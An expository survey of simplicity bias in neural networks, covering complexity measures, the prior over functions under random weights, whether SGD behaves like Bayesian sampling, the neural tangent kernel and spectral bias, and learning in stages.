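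*Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) proves that, for a particular kind of network that outputs a string $s$, the smallest possible size of the weights, suitably measured, grows in proportion to $K(s)/\log_2 K(s)$. Here $K(s)$ is the length of the shortest program that outputs $s$. The result holds in the limit of very complex strings, so it doesn't settle which of two small functions is simpler.

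### Parity and majority on seven bits

Two functions of seven bits show how far these measures can disagree. Parity outputs 1 if an odd number of the bits are 1, and majority outputs 1 if at least four are.

Flipping any of the seven bits changes their parity, so parity has a sensitivity of 7, the maximum. Flipping a bit changes the majority only when the other six are split three against three, which happens in 20 of their 64 settings, so majority has a sensitivity of $7 \times 20/64 \approx 2.19$. The gap widens with more bits, because majority's sensitivity grows only as the square root of the number of bits, as *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions* (2026) notes. With 101 bits, parity has a sensitivity of 101 and majority about 8.

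Majority is also a single linear threshold, $x_1 + \dots + x_7 > 3.5$. No single threshold can compute parity, because parity changes every time the sum goes up by one. Computing parity requires combining all seven bits at once. As *Sensitivity as a Complexity Measure for Sequence Classification Tasks* (2021) explains, even a weighted sum of functions that each combine up to six of the bits does no better than chance.

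| Measure | Parity | Majority |
|---|---|---|
| Linear cuts | more than 1 (7 are enough) | 1 |
| Sensitivity | 7 | 2.19 |
| Degree | 7 | 7 |
| Squared Fourier weight on single bits | 0% | 68% |
| Lempel-Ziv, inputs in numerical order | 91 | 70 |
| Python expression for a list `x` of bits | `sum(x)%2` | `sum(x)>3` |

Parity and majority tie on degree because degree depends only on the largest product with nonzero weight, and about a tenth of majority's squared weight is on the product of all seven bits. They also tie on program length, at least in Python. Parity's truth table is very regular, since it can be built by starting with 0 and then, seven times, appending a copy of everything so far with the bits flipped. Lempel-Ziv can reuse an earlier stretch but has no operation for flipping one, so it gives parity the higher complexity score.

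### Simple in which coordinates?

If we replace the seventh input bit with the parity of all seven, we lose no information, because the first six bits and the parity together determine the seventh. Parity is then just the last input, so one linear cut separates its two values and its sensitivity is 1. Majority is still a linear threshold, because the old seventh bit matters only when the other six contain exactly three ones, and in that case it is the opposite of the parity bit.

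The old seventh bit is now harder to compute. It used to be an input bit, but now it is the parity of all seven new input bits, which has a sensitivity of 7. Any reversible recoding only rearranges the 128 possible inputs, and therefore the set of all functions on them, so if some functions become less sensitive, others must become more sensitive.

The frequency, linearity and sensitivity of a function depend on its input coordinates. Even a change of units can change the frequency. If $x = 10u$, then $\sin(x)$ becomes $\sin(10u)$, which has ten times the frequency in $u$. Rescaling or rotating the inputs does not change the number of linear pieces, but a curved change of coordinates can. For example, separating a disc from its surroundings takes a curved boundary in Cartesian coordinates, but only a single threshold if one of the coordinates is distance from the centre. Kolmogorov complexity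 depends less on the encoding, since recoding the inputs can change it by little more than the length of a program that converts between the two encodings.

Lempel-Ziv scores also depend on the order in which we list the inputs. If we list the 64 inputs with an even number of ones before the 64 with an odd number, the truth table of parity becomes 64 zeros followed by 64 ones, and its score falls from 91 to 21. *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* acknowledges that the order is not a feature of the function, but treats its effect as negligible for simple orders such as the numerical one. The order that lowers parity's score is also simple, so the effect is not negligible for parity, at least.

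### How well the measures agree on networks

The measures agree much better on the functions that networks typically compute. When Teney and colleagues scored networks with random weights and two inputs, Fourier frequency, polynomial order and Lempel-Ziv complexity were closely correlated. The 2018 study of seven-bit functions sampled 100 million random settings of a small network and also found correlations among Lempel-Ziv and several other measures, including the length of a simplified logical expression and a measure related to sensitivity. Entropy had the weakest correlation. It depends only on the proportion of ones in the truth table, so it can't distinguish parity from majority. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023) also report, in *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, that replacing Lempel-Ziv with other measures gives similar results.

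The measures of simplicity agree partly because of which functions are in the sample. According to *Random deep neural networks are biased towards simple functions* (2018), functions whose output barely changes under large changes in the input should also be simple by other measures, but a function can be simple in some other way and still be unlikely to come from a random network. Parity, for example, can be computed by a short program, yet flipping any single input bit changes its output. Paren likewise expects the measures to be highly correlated in practice, except on carefully constructed functions.

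That reading of the evidence seems fair, but two measures that correlate highly over a wide range of functions can disagree about a particular pair. In an underspecified problem, we need to compare predictors that all fit the training data, and the measures could rank those differently. A single score also leaves out a good deal. Teney and colleagues found that networks with different activation functions, the nonlinear step in each unit, produced visibly different patterns that the scores didn't capture. Some of these networks also failed to learn modular arithmetic even after the researchers tuned the networks' complexity bias to suit the task.

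### Effective degree

Most of these measures are hard to compute for a large network. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Optimizing Simplicity via Polynomial Representations*, propose one that is practical for modern image and language models. A polynomial in thousands of pixel values would have far too many terms to fit, so they examine the network only along straight lines between pairs of data points:

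$$x(\alpha) = \alpha x_1 + (1-\alpha)x_2, \qquad 0 \le \alpha \le 1.$$

As $\alpha$ goes from 0 to 1, the network's output traces a curve. They fit this curve with a sum of Chebyshev polynomials, $\sum_k c_k T_k(2\alpha - 1)$, and define its effective degree as

$$\text{ED} = \sum_{k=0}^{K} k\,|c_k|, \qquad \text{ED}_{\text{norm}} = \frac{\sum_k k\,|c_k|}{\sum_k |c_k|}.$$

The network's score is the average over many pairs. If the output rises in a straight line from 0 to 1, the curve is $\tfrac12 T_0 + \tfrac12 T_1$, and the raw and normalised scores are both 0.5. If it falls from 1 to 0 and returns to 1 along a parabola, the curve is $\tfrac12 T_0 + \tfrac12 T_2$, and both scores are 1. Doubling the output doubles the raw score but does not change the normalised one. The normalised score also has a flaw, because adding 10 to the straight line lowers it from 0.5 to about 0.05, although the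 shape is the same.

Zhang and colleagues prove that restricting a polynomial to a random line almost surely preserves its ordinary degree, so averaging over lines ranks polynomials correctly. The proof assumes continuous inputs and doesn't cover the weighted score they use. As a check, they trained networks on polynomials of known degree, and the networks' effective degrees were in the right order.

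The main test was whether effective degree predicts the generalisation gap, the difference between training and test accuracy. The researchers trained a residual network on CIFAR-10 with 27 combinations of batch size, learning rate and weight decay. Effective degree correlated more strongly with the gap than did either the size of the weights or sharpness, which measures how much the loss rises when the weights change slightly. Among models fine-tuned on ImageNet, effective degree increased as the gap widened, while sharpness decreased. For each measure, the researchers report the best result over several variants, which tends to inflate the correlations.

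They also measured the effective degree of a small transformer as it learned division modulo 97. Such networks first memorise the training examples and only much later start getting unseen ones right, a delay known as grokking. Effective degree rose during memorisation, peaked at about the time the loss on unseen examples dropped, and then declined. By this measure, the solution that generalised was simpler than the memorised one.

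Because the score is differentiable, training can penalise it directly. The penalty raised the accuracy of a small vision transformer on CIFAR-10 from 87.8% to 90.8%. It also raised the average accuracy of a larger image model, fine-tuned on ImageNet, from 53.7% to 55.3% on five shifted test sets. Gains on three language tasks were mostly within the variation between random seeds. The penalty roughly doubles the compute needed for training.

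Effective degree also depends on coordinates, since a straight line between two images in pixel space is usually not straight in another representation. On CIFAR-10, the penalty gave smaller gains when the lines were drawn between the network's internal representations than in pixel space. It gave none when they were drawn between images of random noise, so it seems to work only along lines that pass near real data. However, the measure predicted the generalisation gap almost as well with noise images.

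A lower effective degree also doesn't guarantee that a network has learned the intended feature. Zhang and colleagues joined pictures of handwritten zeros and ones to photographs of cars and trucks, so that either half was enough to predict the label. Accuracy was above 99.8% with or without the complexity penalty. It fell to about 48%, roughly chance, when they randomised the digits, and didn't change when they randomised the photographs. The digits are the simpler feature, so penalising complexity doesn't push the network towards using the photographs.

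## Are untrained networks already biased toward simple functions?

Choosing a network's weights at random produces a simple function far more often than choosing uniformly among all functions would. Gradient descent starts from random weights, so this bias could explain why trained networks favour simple functions, if they do. Researchers disagree about how much gradient descent adds to this bias.

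### From random weights to functions

Every setting of a network's weights gives one function. *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* calls this correspondence the parameter-function map. To study it, researchers draw the weights at random many times and count how often each function appears. The probability of drawing the function $f$, also known as its prior probability, is

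$$P(f) = \Pr_\theta\,[\,f_\theta = f\,],$$

where $\theta$ stands for all the weights and $f_\theta$ for the function they give.

For a single unit with two input bits, we can calculate the probability of each function exactly. The unit outputs 1 if $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + b > 0$ and 0 otherwise, so a line separates the inputs that give 1 from those that give 0. The four possible inputs are the corners of a square. If $w_1$, $w_2$ and $b$ are drawn independently from a standard normal distribution, the line misses the square about 55% of the time, and the output is then the same for all four inputs, even though only 2 of the 16 functions of two bits are constant. The function that copies $x_1$ has a probability of 4.8%, and AND, which outputs 1 only if both bits are 1, has a probability of 1.5%. The parity of the two bits never appears, because no line separates its two classes.

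The 2018 study drew random weights ten billion times for a network with seven input bits and two hidden layers of 40 units, which can compute almost all of the $2^{128} \approx 3 \times 10^{38}$ functions of seven bits. Some functions came up many times, whereas ten billion draws would almost certainly never repeat a function if all were equally likely. The $r$-th most frequent function had a probability of about $1/(88.7\,r)$, which gives about 1% for the most common one. The frequent functions all had low Lempel-Ziv complexity, and the relationship between rank and probability hardly depended on the distribution used for the weights. The researchers estimate that the probabilities span 39 orders of magnitude, but most of that range is extrapolation, since ten billion draws can't measure a probability much below one in ten billion.

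### The simplicity bound

A short argument from coding explains why frequent functions have to be simple. An efficient code gives common items short codewords, with about $-\log_2 P(f)$ bits for the function $f$. Anyone who knows the network's layout and the distribution of its weights can calculate $P$, rebuild the code and decode the function. So if $c$ is the number of bits needed to describe the network and the decoding procedure, the Kolmogorov complexity of $f$ satisfies

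$$K(f) \le -\log_2 P(f) + c, \qquad\text{or}\qquad P(f) \le 2^{-K(f) + c}.$$

In practice researchers replace $K$ with an estimate $\tilde K$, such as Lempel-Ziv complexity, and write the bound as

$$P(f) \le 2^{-a\tilde K(f) + b}.$$

The constants $a$ and $b$ depend on the network but not on the function. Dingle, Camargo and Louis derived this version in 2018 for input-output maps in general, and it also describes the map from RNA sequences to their folded structures.

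The bound is only informative if describing the network takes much less information than describing a typical function. This is true when the number of input bits $n$ is large, because the network's description grows with the logarithm of $n$, while a truth table has $2^n$ bits. With seven inputs, the table has only 128 bits. A program that describes a network and decodes its functions could easily be longer than that, so the evidence for the bound at this size comes from the sampling rather than the proof.

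The bound also requires many more weight settings than functions, a large number of functions, and a nonlinear map. The map must also not produce mainly pseudorandom outputs, whose complexity Lempel-Ziv overstates, as it does for the digits of π. The 2018 study describes this condition as perhaps the least understood. There is some evidence that it holds, since none of the sampled functions had both high probability and high complexity.

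An upper bound prevents complex functions from having high probability, but it doesn't make every simple function likely. Parity, for instance, has a short program, but a single unit has zero probability of computing it. Even a uniform distribution over all functions would satisfy the inequality, because $K(f)$ can't exceed 128 by more than a constant. The researchers say their argument doesn't prove that a map is biased, only that any bias will follow the bound. Randomly drawn functions tend to have probabilities close to the bound on a logarithmic scale, but a particular simple function's probability can still be far below it.

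### Why a slightly weaker bias is not enough

Complex functions are individually rare under the prior, but there are a great many of them. The number of functions with complexity $K$ grows roughly as $2^K$, because each extra bit doubles the number of possible programs. If each of them has a probability of about $2^{-\alpha K}$, their total probability is

$$P(K) \approx 2^K \times 2^{-\alpha K} = 2^{(1-\alpha)K}.$$

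With $\alpha = 1$ the two factors cancel, and a randomly drawn function is as likely to have a complexity of 100 bits as of 20. So even a network with this bias doesn't usually start with a simple function, though it does so far more often than a uniform choice would, since that would nearly always give a very complex one.

If $\alpha$ is 0.9, an individual simple function is still much more likely than an individual complex one, but functions with a complexity of 128 bits are together about 7,000 times as likely as those with a complexity near zero. Half of all draws have a complexity within ten bits of the maximum, compared with about 8% when $\alpha = 1$.

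In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2025; preprint 2023), Mingard, Rees and colleagues tested how a weaker bias affects learning. Their networks had seven input bits and ten layers, with 40 units in each hidden layer. They used the tanh activation function, an S-shaped curve that maps any number to a value between −1 and 1. With tanh, the spread of the random weights controls the strength of the bias. When the spread is large enough, small differences between inputs grow from layer to layer, so similar inputs often get different outputs. With ReLU, the activation that replaces negative numbers with zero, the spread has almost no effect on the bias.

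The researchers drew 100 million sets of weights at each of several scales. At a weight scale of 1, the distribution over complexity was nearly flat. At a scale of 8, most of the sampled functions were complex, even though the simplest functions were each about $10^{25}$ times as likely as the average function. The average function has a probability of only $3 \times 10^{-39}$, so each of the simplest functions had a probability of about $3 \times 10^{-14}$.

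They then chose target functions of varying complexity, trained networks on 64 of the 128 inputs until the networks made no errors on those inputs, and tested them on the other 64. For each target they trained from 1,000 random starting points, using a variant of stochastic gradient descent (SGD) that concentrates on the examples a network gets wrong. There are $2^{64} \approx 2 \times 10^{19}$ ways to label the test inputs, all consistent with the training data.

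On simple targets, networks that started at scale 1 made far fewer test errors than those that started at scale 8. The advantage shrank as the targets became more complex, and both did poorly on very complex targets. The most common learned function at scale 1 was usually simpler than the target, while the functions learned at scale 8 were usually more complex. In one comparison with 100 training inputs, 10,000 samples included no solutions with a Lempel-Ziv complexity above about 70 at scale 1, and none below about 70 at scale 8.

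A larger weight scale also gives gradient descent a different starting point, so the difference in test errors could have a cause other than the prior. To check this, the researchers predicted the results without using gradient descent. By Bayes' rule, if we draw weights at random and keep only those that fit a training set $S$, the probability of $f$ is

$$P_B(f \mid S) = \frac{P(f)}{P(S)} \quad \text{if } f \text{ fits } S, \text{ and 0 otherwise,}$$

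where $P(S)$ is the total prior probability of all functions that fit. A function with error rate $\varepsilon$ fits $m$ randomly chosen examples with probability $(1-\varepsilon)^m$. For 64 examples and an error rate of 10%, that is about one in a thousand.

For each level of complexity, the researchers averaged this factor over the five most accurate functions they had found and multiplied it by $P(K)$. The products matched the main trends in the complexity of trained networks at both weight scales and for several targets and training-set sizes. This is good evidence that the prior matters in this system. Training data rule out inaccurate functions. The remaining functions concentrate near the target's complexity under a flat prior, but tend to be more complex than the target when complex functions dominate the prior.

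### From seven bits to images

Researchers can estimate a seven-bit function's probability, its complexity and its error on all 128 possible inputs. These measurements are impossible on photographs. Researchers can also choose how complex the target is without changing the network.

But the training set here contains half of all possible inputs, whereas an image classifier trains on a tiny fraction of possible images. Strings of bits also have no edges, objects or backgrounds, so these experiments reveal little about how networks learn useful features. The researchers could weaken the simplicity bias but not strengthen it much, so they couldn't test whether a stronger bias would help or harm.

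Mingard and colleagues tested for the same pattern in fully connected networks trained on 1,000 MNIST digits and 5,000 CIFAR-10 photographs. Test error rose with larger initial weights and with more layers, both of which weaken the bias. On MNIST, random networks with larger weights also had more inputs close to a decision boundary, and corrupting 25% or 50% of the training labels reduced their disadvantage after training. These results agree with the seven-bit results, but the networks were too large to repeat the Bayesian prediction.

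They separate the question of why networks with so many parameters generalise at all from the question of why some generalise better than others. Their results concern the first question. They expect that much of the progress in models such as GPT-4 comes from biases that the optimiser introduces.

### Does gradient descent follow the prior?

If gradient descent adds no bias of its own, it should find each function about as often as we would by sampling weights at random and keeping only those that fit the training data. Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues compared these two probabilities in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2020). They trained a network with two hidden layers of 1,024 units on 10,000 MNIST images to tell even digits from odd ones. They treated two trained networks as the same function if both gave the same labels to 100 test images, which leaves $2^{100} \approx 10^{30}$ possible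 functions.

They trained the network a million times with SGD, stopping each run as soon as it made no training errors. Drawing weights at random yields too few networks that fit the training data, so they used an approximation. As the layers of a random network get wider, its outputs approach a Gaussian process, a distribution from which they could directly sample predictions consistent with the training data. They took a million samples.

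The average test error was 1.88% for SGD and 1.61% for the Gaussian process. The two samples shared 913 functions, which accounted for 97.7% of the SGD runs and 99.96% of the Gaussian process samples. A few tens of functions made up 90% of the probability under either method, and the two methods usually gave each of these functions probabilities within a factor of ten of each other. The researchers found similar correlations for other optimisers, for convolutional networks on pictures of clothing and for a network that classified film reviews. They concluded that the architecture is the main source of the inductive bias and that SGD makes only second-order changes.

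The agreement is striking, but the figure of $10^{30}$ functions makes it look somewhat more informative than it is. With errors below 2%, a typical function gets only one or two of the 100 test images wrong. The researchers found that errors on different images were roughly independent, so a function's probability is close to the product of its probabilities for each image. Much of the agreement could therefore come from the same images being difficult for both methods. The test images also came from the same distribution as the training images. Two predictors that label all the test images alike count as one function here, even if they would disagree after a distribution shift.

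Some results also suggested that SGD contributes. In the 2018 study, trained seven-bit networks agreed much less closely with the Gaussian process when the researchers assumed a smaller spread of weights. Yet the measured variance of trained networks' weights was about ten times smaller than the researchers had assumed when calculating their bounds on test error. With the measured variance, the bounds exceeded 50%, which is useless for a task with two classes. The researchers suggested that SGD may find better solutions than random sampling does, perhaps because it favours flat regions, where small changes to the weights barely affect the loss.

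### Guess and check

Another way to separate the architecture's effect from the optimiser's is to find weights without using gradients. In *Loss Landscapes Are All You Need*, Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023) drew random weights until a network classified every training example correctly, a method called guess and check. They reported that with very few training examples, this method reached test accuracy comparable to SGD's.

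One explanation is the volume hypothesis, which holds that among all the weights that fit the training data, those that generalise well occupy far more space than those that don't. Gradient descent would then find good solutions mainly because they take up so much of that space. Scherlis and Belrose (2025) note in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* that, because networks usually start from uniform or Gaussian weights, this hypothesis predicts much the same as the idea that SGD samples from the prior.

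The experiments used a small convolutional network with more than 10,000 weights, each drawn uniformly between −1 and 1. The network had to separate two classes of MNIST or CIFAR-10 images, with 2 to 32 training images and 10,000 test images. With some weights, the same network can fit the training images but misclassify all 10,000 test images. The training sets had to be tiny because random guessing would label all 32 images correctly only once in about 4.3 billion attempts.

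The researchers rescaled the weights of each layer to a standard size and compared guess and check with SGD only among networks with similar training loss. According to their slides, *Loss landscape is all you need*, SGD would do much better than guess and check without this grouping, because most networks found by guessing have a higher loss. Networks with a lower loss also generalised better, even among those that classified every training image correctly. So the experiment suggests that SGD has little advantage over guessing at a given loss, but it reaches a low loss more often.

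Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, repeated the comparison and came to the opposite conclusion. They, too, kept only networks with no training errors, and used at most 32 training examples. SGD generalised better than guess and check, and they attribute the earlier result to the choice of initial weights and the way Chiang and colleagues normalised the loss. Making the network wider improved results for SGD but not for guess and check. If that holds generally, architecture alone can't explain why larger networks often generalise better.

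### Results from larger training sets

Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, suspected that the disagreement came partly from differences in the amount of training data. They cite a 2026 study by Yang, Zhang, Shang and Zhang that used methods from molecular dynamics and larger training sets. In many of its models, typical low-loss solutions generalised about as well as, or better than, those found by carefully tuned SGD, although in one case the effect disappeared in wide networks.

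To study training sets of intermediate size, Pakman and colleagues used networks whose weights could only be 1 or −1, the smallest with 75,958 weights. They used the Wang-Landau algorithm from statistical physics to estimate how many weight settings give each combination of training and test accuracy. The algorithm takes a random walk, flipping a few weights at a time, and penalises a combination each time the walk visits it, which makes return visits less likely. Once the walk visits all combinations about equally often, the accumulated penalties show how common each one is. The longest calculation took 645 hours.

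The table gives test accuracy in per cent for the smallest network, with ten classes. "Random" is the most common test accuracy among weight settings that fit every training image.

| Training images | MNIST, random | MNIST, gradient descent | Fashion-MNIST, random | Fashion-MNIST, gradient descent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5 | 58.7 | 31.7 | 58.8 |
| 300 | 66.6 | 83.2 | 62.1 | 76.5 |
| 600 | 75.0 | 88.5 | 67.3 | 76.4 |

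Gradient descent's lead on MNIST fell from 30 percentage points to 13.5, and its lead on Fashion-MNIST, a collection of clothing pictures, fell from 27 to 9. The trend was similar for a wider network but less regular for a deeper one, where the lead on MNIST grew from 8.3 to 12.6 points between 300 and 600 images. Pakman and colleagues conclude that the optimiser's bias matters most when data are scarce and that the architecture matters more as data increase.

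Measuring the gap in percentage points makes this conclusion look stronger than it is, because any gap must shrink as both methods approach 100% accuracy. On MNIST, random solutions made 1.7 times as many errors as gradient descent with 30 training images and 2.2 times as many with 600, so by this measure the advantage of gradient descent grew. On Fashion-MNIST, the ratio fell from 1.7 to 1.4. Binary weights also require a special form of gradient descent, and 600 images is still a very small training set, so extrapolating to large networks with ordinary weights would be risky.

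Pakman and colleagues also argue that volume is a poor fundamental explanation, because whether a solution generalises depends on the correct labels for unseen inputs. If those labels changed, a region of weight space that had generalised well would now generalise badly. A bias towards simple functions is a property of the network and the distribution of its weights, and it leads to good generalisation when the target function is also simple.

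### Why random solutions can generalise

Mathematicians can now prove that random solutions generalise under certain conditions. Buzaglo, Harel and colleagues (2024), in *How Uniform Random Weights Induce Non-uniform Bias*, start from the probability $p$ that random weights compute the target function exactly. All such weights fit the training data, so at least a fraction $p$ of weight space does. A function with an error rate above $\varepsilon$ fits $n$ independent examples with probability at most $(1-\varepsilon)^n$. Among the weights that fit, the expected share with an error rate above $\varepsilon$ is therefore at most

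$$\frac{(1-\varepsilon)^n}{p}.$$

Even if $p$ is $2^{-100}$, 1,500 examples are enough to bring the share of solutions with more than 5% error below 1%, because the number of examples needed grows only with $\log(1/p)$. $p$ can be fairly large when a small network can compute the target, because a large network can imitate a small one in very many ways.

That proof covers weights that take a limited number of values. With continuous weights, exact imitations usually occupy no volume at all, so a proof has to show that the imitation survives small changes to every weight. Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, proved this for ReLU networks in October 2026. Suppose that a network of width $w$ and depth $d$ closely approximates the target, and that we draw a network of width $W$ and depth $D$ uniformly from all those that fit $n$ examples to a given precision. With high probability, the share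 of inputs on which it misses that precision is at most of the order of

$$\frac{w\,d\,W D}{n},$$

apart from logarithmic factors and the numbers of inputs and outputs. For a small network of width 10 and depth 3 inside a large one of width 1,000 and depth 10, the numerator is 300,000, while the large network has about nine million weights.

The bound is weaker when some training labels are wrong. If a fixed fraction $\eta$ of the labels are wrong, the error bound is of the order of $W\eta$ for deep networks and large training sets. With a width $W$ of 1,000 and 1% wrong labels, the bound is about 10, which guarantees nothing because an error rate cannot exceed 1. Neither proof shows whether gradient descent does better than a random draw, because both give only an upper limit on the random draw's error.

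## Does gradient descent learn simple functions first?

Gradient descent usually learns simple functions first, by several measures of simplicity. Early in training, a network tends to compute a smoother or more nearly linear function than it does at the end. The final function may still be complex, because gradient descent can fit the simple part of a target first and then fit the rest, including wrong labels. Further training replaces the early function unless something prevents it.

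### How fast each part of the error shrinks

Suppose we train a network $f_\theta$ on squared error, and write $r_i = f_\theta(x_i) - y_i$ for its error on training example $i$. Gradient descent with step size $\eta$ changes the weights by $-\eta\sum_i r_i \nabla_\theta f_\theta(x_i)$, leaving out a constant factor. If the step is small, the output at any input $x$ changes by

$$\Delta f(x) \approx -\eta \sum_i K(x, x_i)\, r_i, \qquad K(x,x') = \nabla_\theta f_\theta(x)\cdot\nabla_\theta f_\theta(x').$$

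The function $K$ is the neural tangent kernel. It is large for two inputs when the weight changes that raise the output at one also raise it at the other.

If $K$ stays fixed during training, we can split the errors into parts that shrink independently. The values $K(x_i, x_j)$ form a matrix, and each eigenvector of this matrix is a pattern of errors that keeps its shape as it shrinks. Each step multiplies a pattern with eigenvalue $\lambda$ by $1 - \eta\lambda$, so the fraction left after $t$ steps is about

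$$e^{-\eta\lambda t}.$$

At $\eta t = 5$, a pattern with $\lambda = 1$ has 0.7% of its error left, while one with $\lambda = 0.01$ still has 95%. The second pattern's error takes 100 times as many steps to shrink as far. With many training examples, the patterns approach the kernel's eigenfunctions, which are functions of the input.

The eigenvalues depend on the network and the inputs, but not the labels. For inputs spread evenly around a circle, the eigenfunctions of a very wide, fully connected network are waves. *The Convergence Rate of Neural Networks for Learned Functions of Different Frequencies* (2019) reports that the time to learn a wave grows as the square of its frequency, so frequency 10 takes 100 times as long as frequency 1.

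Low frequency doesn't guarantee fast learning, however. The same work shows that two-layer ReLU networks without biases, the constants that units add to their weighted sums, can't represent odd frequencies above 1. A ReLU unit turns its weighted sum $z$ into $z/2 + |z|/2$, so the whole network is a linear function plus one that takes the same value at $x$ and $-x$. A wave of frequency 1 has this form because it is linear in the inputs, but a wave of frequency 3 does not, so the network can learn frequency 4 but not frequency 3.

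With a fixed kernel, every component of the training error eventually shrinks to zero unless its eigenvalue is zero, so the order of learning doesn't affect the final fit to the training data. Between the training examples, the network converges to a particular minimum-norm solution. Minimising the norm favours smooth functions, but the solution must still match every label.

### When the kernel stays fixed

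*Neural Tangent Kernel* (Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler, 2018) showed that the kernel stays constant during training in the limit of infinitely wide layers. *Position* (2025), which argues for studying simple linear models first, gives the intuition. If $p$ features jointly fit the target, each has to move by only about $1/\sqrt{p}$ for their combined effect on the output to be of order one. With 10,000 features, each moves by about 0.01, so the features hardly change.

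Researchers call this the lazy regime, and contrast it with the rich or feature-learning regime, in which the kernel changes during training. Large initial weights favour lazy training. According to *On the Cone Effect in the Learning Dynamics* (2025), the regime also depends on the relative size of the weights in different layers and on the weights' effective rank, roughly the number of independent directions they cover. A network can be in both regimes at once. *Mixed Dynamics In Linear Networks* (2024) describes linear networks that are lazy along weak directions of the function they compute and learn features along strong ones.

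The exponential formula therefore describes very wide networks with large initial weights well, but is only a rough guide to many others. *From Lazy to Rich* (2024) notes that lazy training can explain how networks reach a low loss, but cannot fully explain why they generalise as well as they do from standard initial weights.

### Spectral bias

In *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks*, Rahaman, Baratin and colleagues (2018) observed the preference for low frequencies in ordinary ReLU networks. They trained a network with six layers of 256 units on a sum of ten sine waves, with frequencies from 5 to 50, sampled at 200 evenly spaced points. The network fitted the low frequencies first, even when the highest frequency had ten times the amplitude of the lowest, so fitting the highest would have reduced the loss far more.

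They suggest an explanation that doesn't require a fixed kernel. The size of a ReLU network's weights limits how steep its function can be, which limits the size of its high-frequency components. Gradient descent increases the weights only gradually, so the network learns high frequencies later. In the experiment, the weights did grow as the network fitted higher frequencies. Small random changes to the trained weights also damaged the high frequencies much more than the low ones, which suggests that weights giving high frequencies occupy a small volume of weight space. This fits with the bias of random weights towards simple functions.

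Images have too many dimensions for a direct Fourier analysis, so the researchers added waves to the labels of two classes of MNIST digits. With a high-frequency wave, the error on clean validation labels fell early in training, then rose again as the network fitted the wave. In a related experiment, the network matched the true labels at around step 200, then fitted noise for the rest of training. Low-frequency noise did more harm because the network learned it along with the digits.

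### The shape of the data

A function can vary quickly along the data while varying slowly in the space that contains them. Rahaman and colleagues demonstrated this with points on a flower-shaped curve in the plane:

$$\gamma_L(z) = \big(1 + \tfrac12\sin(2\pi L z)\big)\,\big(\cos 2\pi z,\ \sin 2\pi z\big), \qquad 0 \le z \le 1.$$

Here $L$ is the number of petals, and $L = 0$ gives a circle. The network received the two coordinates of each point and had to learn a sum of waves along the curve, with frequencies from 20 to 200. The more petals the curve had, the more easily the network learned the high frequencies.

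Suppose the target is $\sin(2\pi \cdot 20 z)$, which rises and falls 20 times along the curve. On a flower with 20 petals, the target equals $2(\lVert x\rVert - 1)$, where $\lVert x\rVert$ is the distance from the centre, so the network only has to learn a very smooth function of the plane. On a circle, every point is the same distance from the centre, so the network has to produce all 20 oscillations. The target is the same function of $z$ in both cases, but it is much easier to learn on the flower.

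This experiment also illustrates underspecification. The researchers trained two networks, identical except for their initial weights, to classify points on the 20-petal curve according to a wave of frequency 200. Both were almost perfect on the curve, but their decision boundaries were very different elsewhere in the plane. So a bias towards low frequencies doesn't fully determine how a network classifies points away from the data.

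### A linear classifier first

For image classifiers, Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019), in *SGD on Neural Networks Learns Functions of Increasing Complexity*, compared networks during training with a linear classifier. Equal accuracy would be weak evidence of similarity, since two classifiers can be right about different images. They therefore measured how much of the network's success the linear classifier could account for. Let $Y$ be the label, $F$ the network's prediction and $L$ the linear classifier's prediction. The mutual information $I(F;Y)$ is the number of bits that $F$ provides about $Y$, and $I(F;Y\mid L)$ is the number it still provides to someone who already knows $L$. The part that $L$ explains is

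$$\mu_Y(F;L) = I(F;Y) - I(F;Y\mid L).$$

If the network's prediction adds nothing to the linear classifier's, the second term is zero and the linear classifier explains everything.

In the first phase of training on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and an artificial task, a linear classifier explained most of the network's performance. This phase lasted until the network was about as accurate as the best linear classifier. At the end of it, on the task of separating the first five CIFAR-10 classes from the last five, the linear classifier explained 80% of the network's information about the label. A random classifier that was equally informative about the labels would have explained only 31%.

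The 80% figure is somewhat inflated, because several linear classifiers do equally well on this task and the researchers chose the one that best matched the network. They also point out that the network's decision boundary may be complicated at this stage, even though its answers mostly agree with a linear classifier's.

They repeated the comparison with an 18-layer residual network and convolutional networks of two, four and six layers. The amount the shallower networks explained levelled off earlier, as we would expect if complexity increases during training. However, the phases were less distinct for the four- and six-layer networks. Depth may also be a poor measure of simplicity.

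The linear classifier kept explaining the same amount of performance even after the network had fitted every training label. That doesn't mean the final function is simple. The researchers analyse a model in which the first of $d$ input coordinates agrees with the label except in a fraction $p$ of examples. Each example also has a 1 in one other coordinate, chosen at random. There are far fewer than $\sqrt{d}$ training examples, so they almost never share this extra coordinate, and gradient descent on a linear classifier can fit the exceptions by putting weight on their extra coordinates. A new example almost always has a different extra coordinate, so the classifier relies on the first coordinate and is right with probability $1-p$, provided its initial weights weren't too large. The final classifier has memorised the noise, but this rarely affects its predictions on new inputs from the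 same distribution.

### Learning in stages

With small initial weights, the loss often stays almost level for a long time, drops sharply, and then levels off again. A network with two linear layers shows why. Suppose the inputs are uncorrelated and have equal variance, and let $s$ be the strength of the relationship between the output and one input direction. If the two layers start with equal weights along this direction, the product $a$ of those weights follows

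$$\frac{da}{dt} = 2a(s-a).$$

The factor $a$ appears because each layer's gradient is proportional to the other layer's weight, so learning is very slow while both are small. If two directions have strengths 1 and 0.5 and both start at $a = 10^{-6}$, the stronger is half learned at $t \approx 6.9$, when the weaker has reached only 0.2% of its final value. The weaker is half learned at $t \approx 13.1$. A fixed kernel would give both directions the same eigenvalue, so both errors would shrink at the same rate. Small initial weights therefore make the order of learning depend on the labels as well as the inputs.

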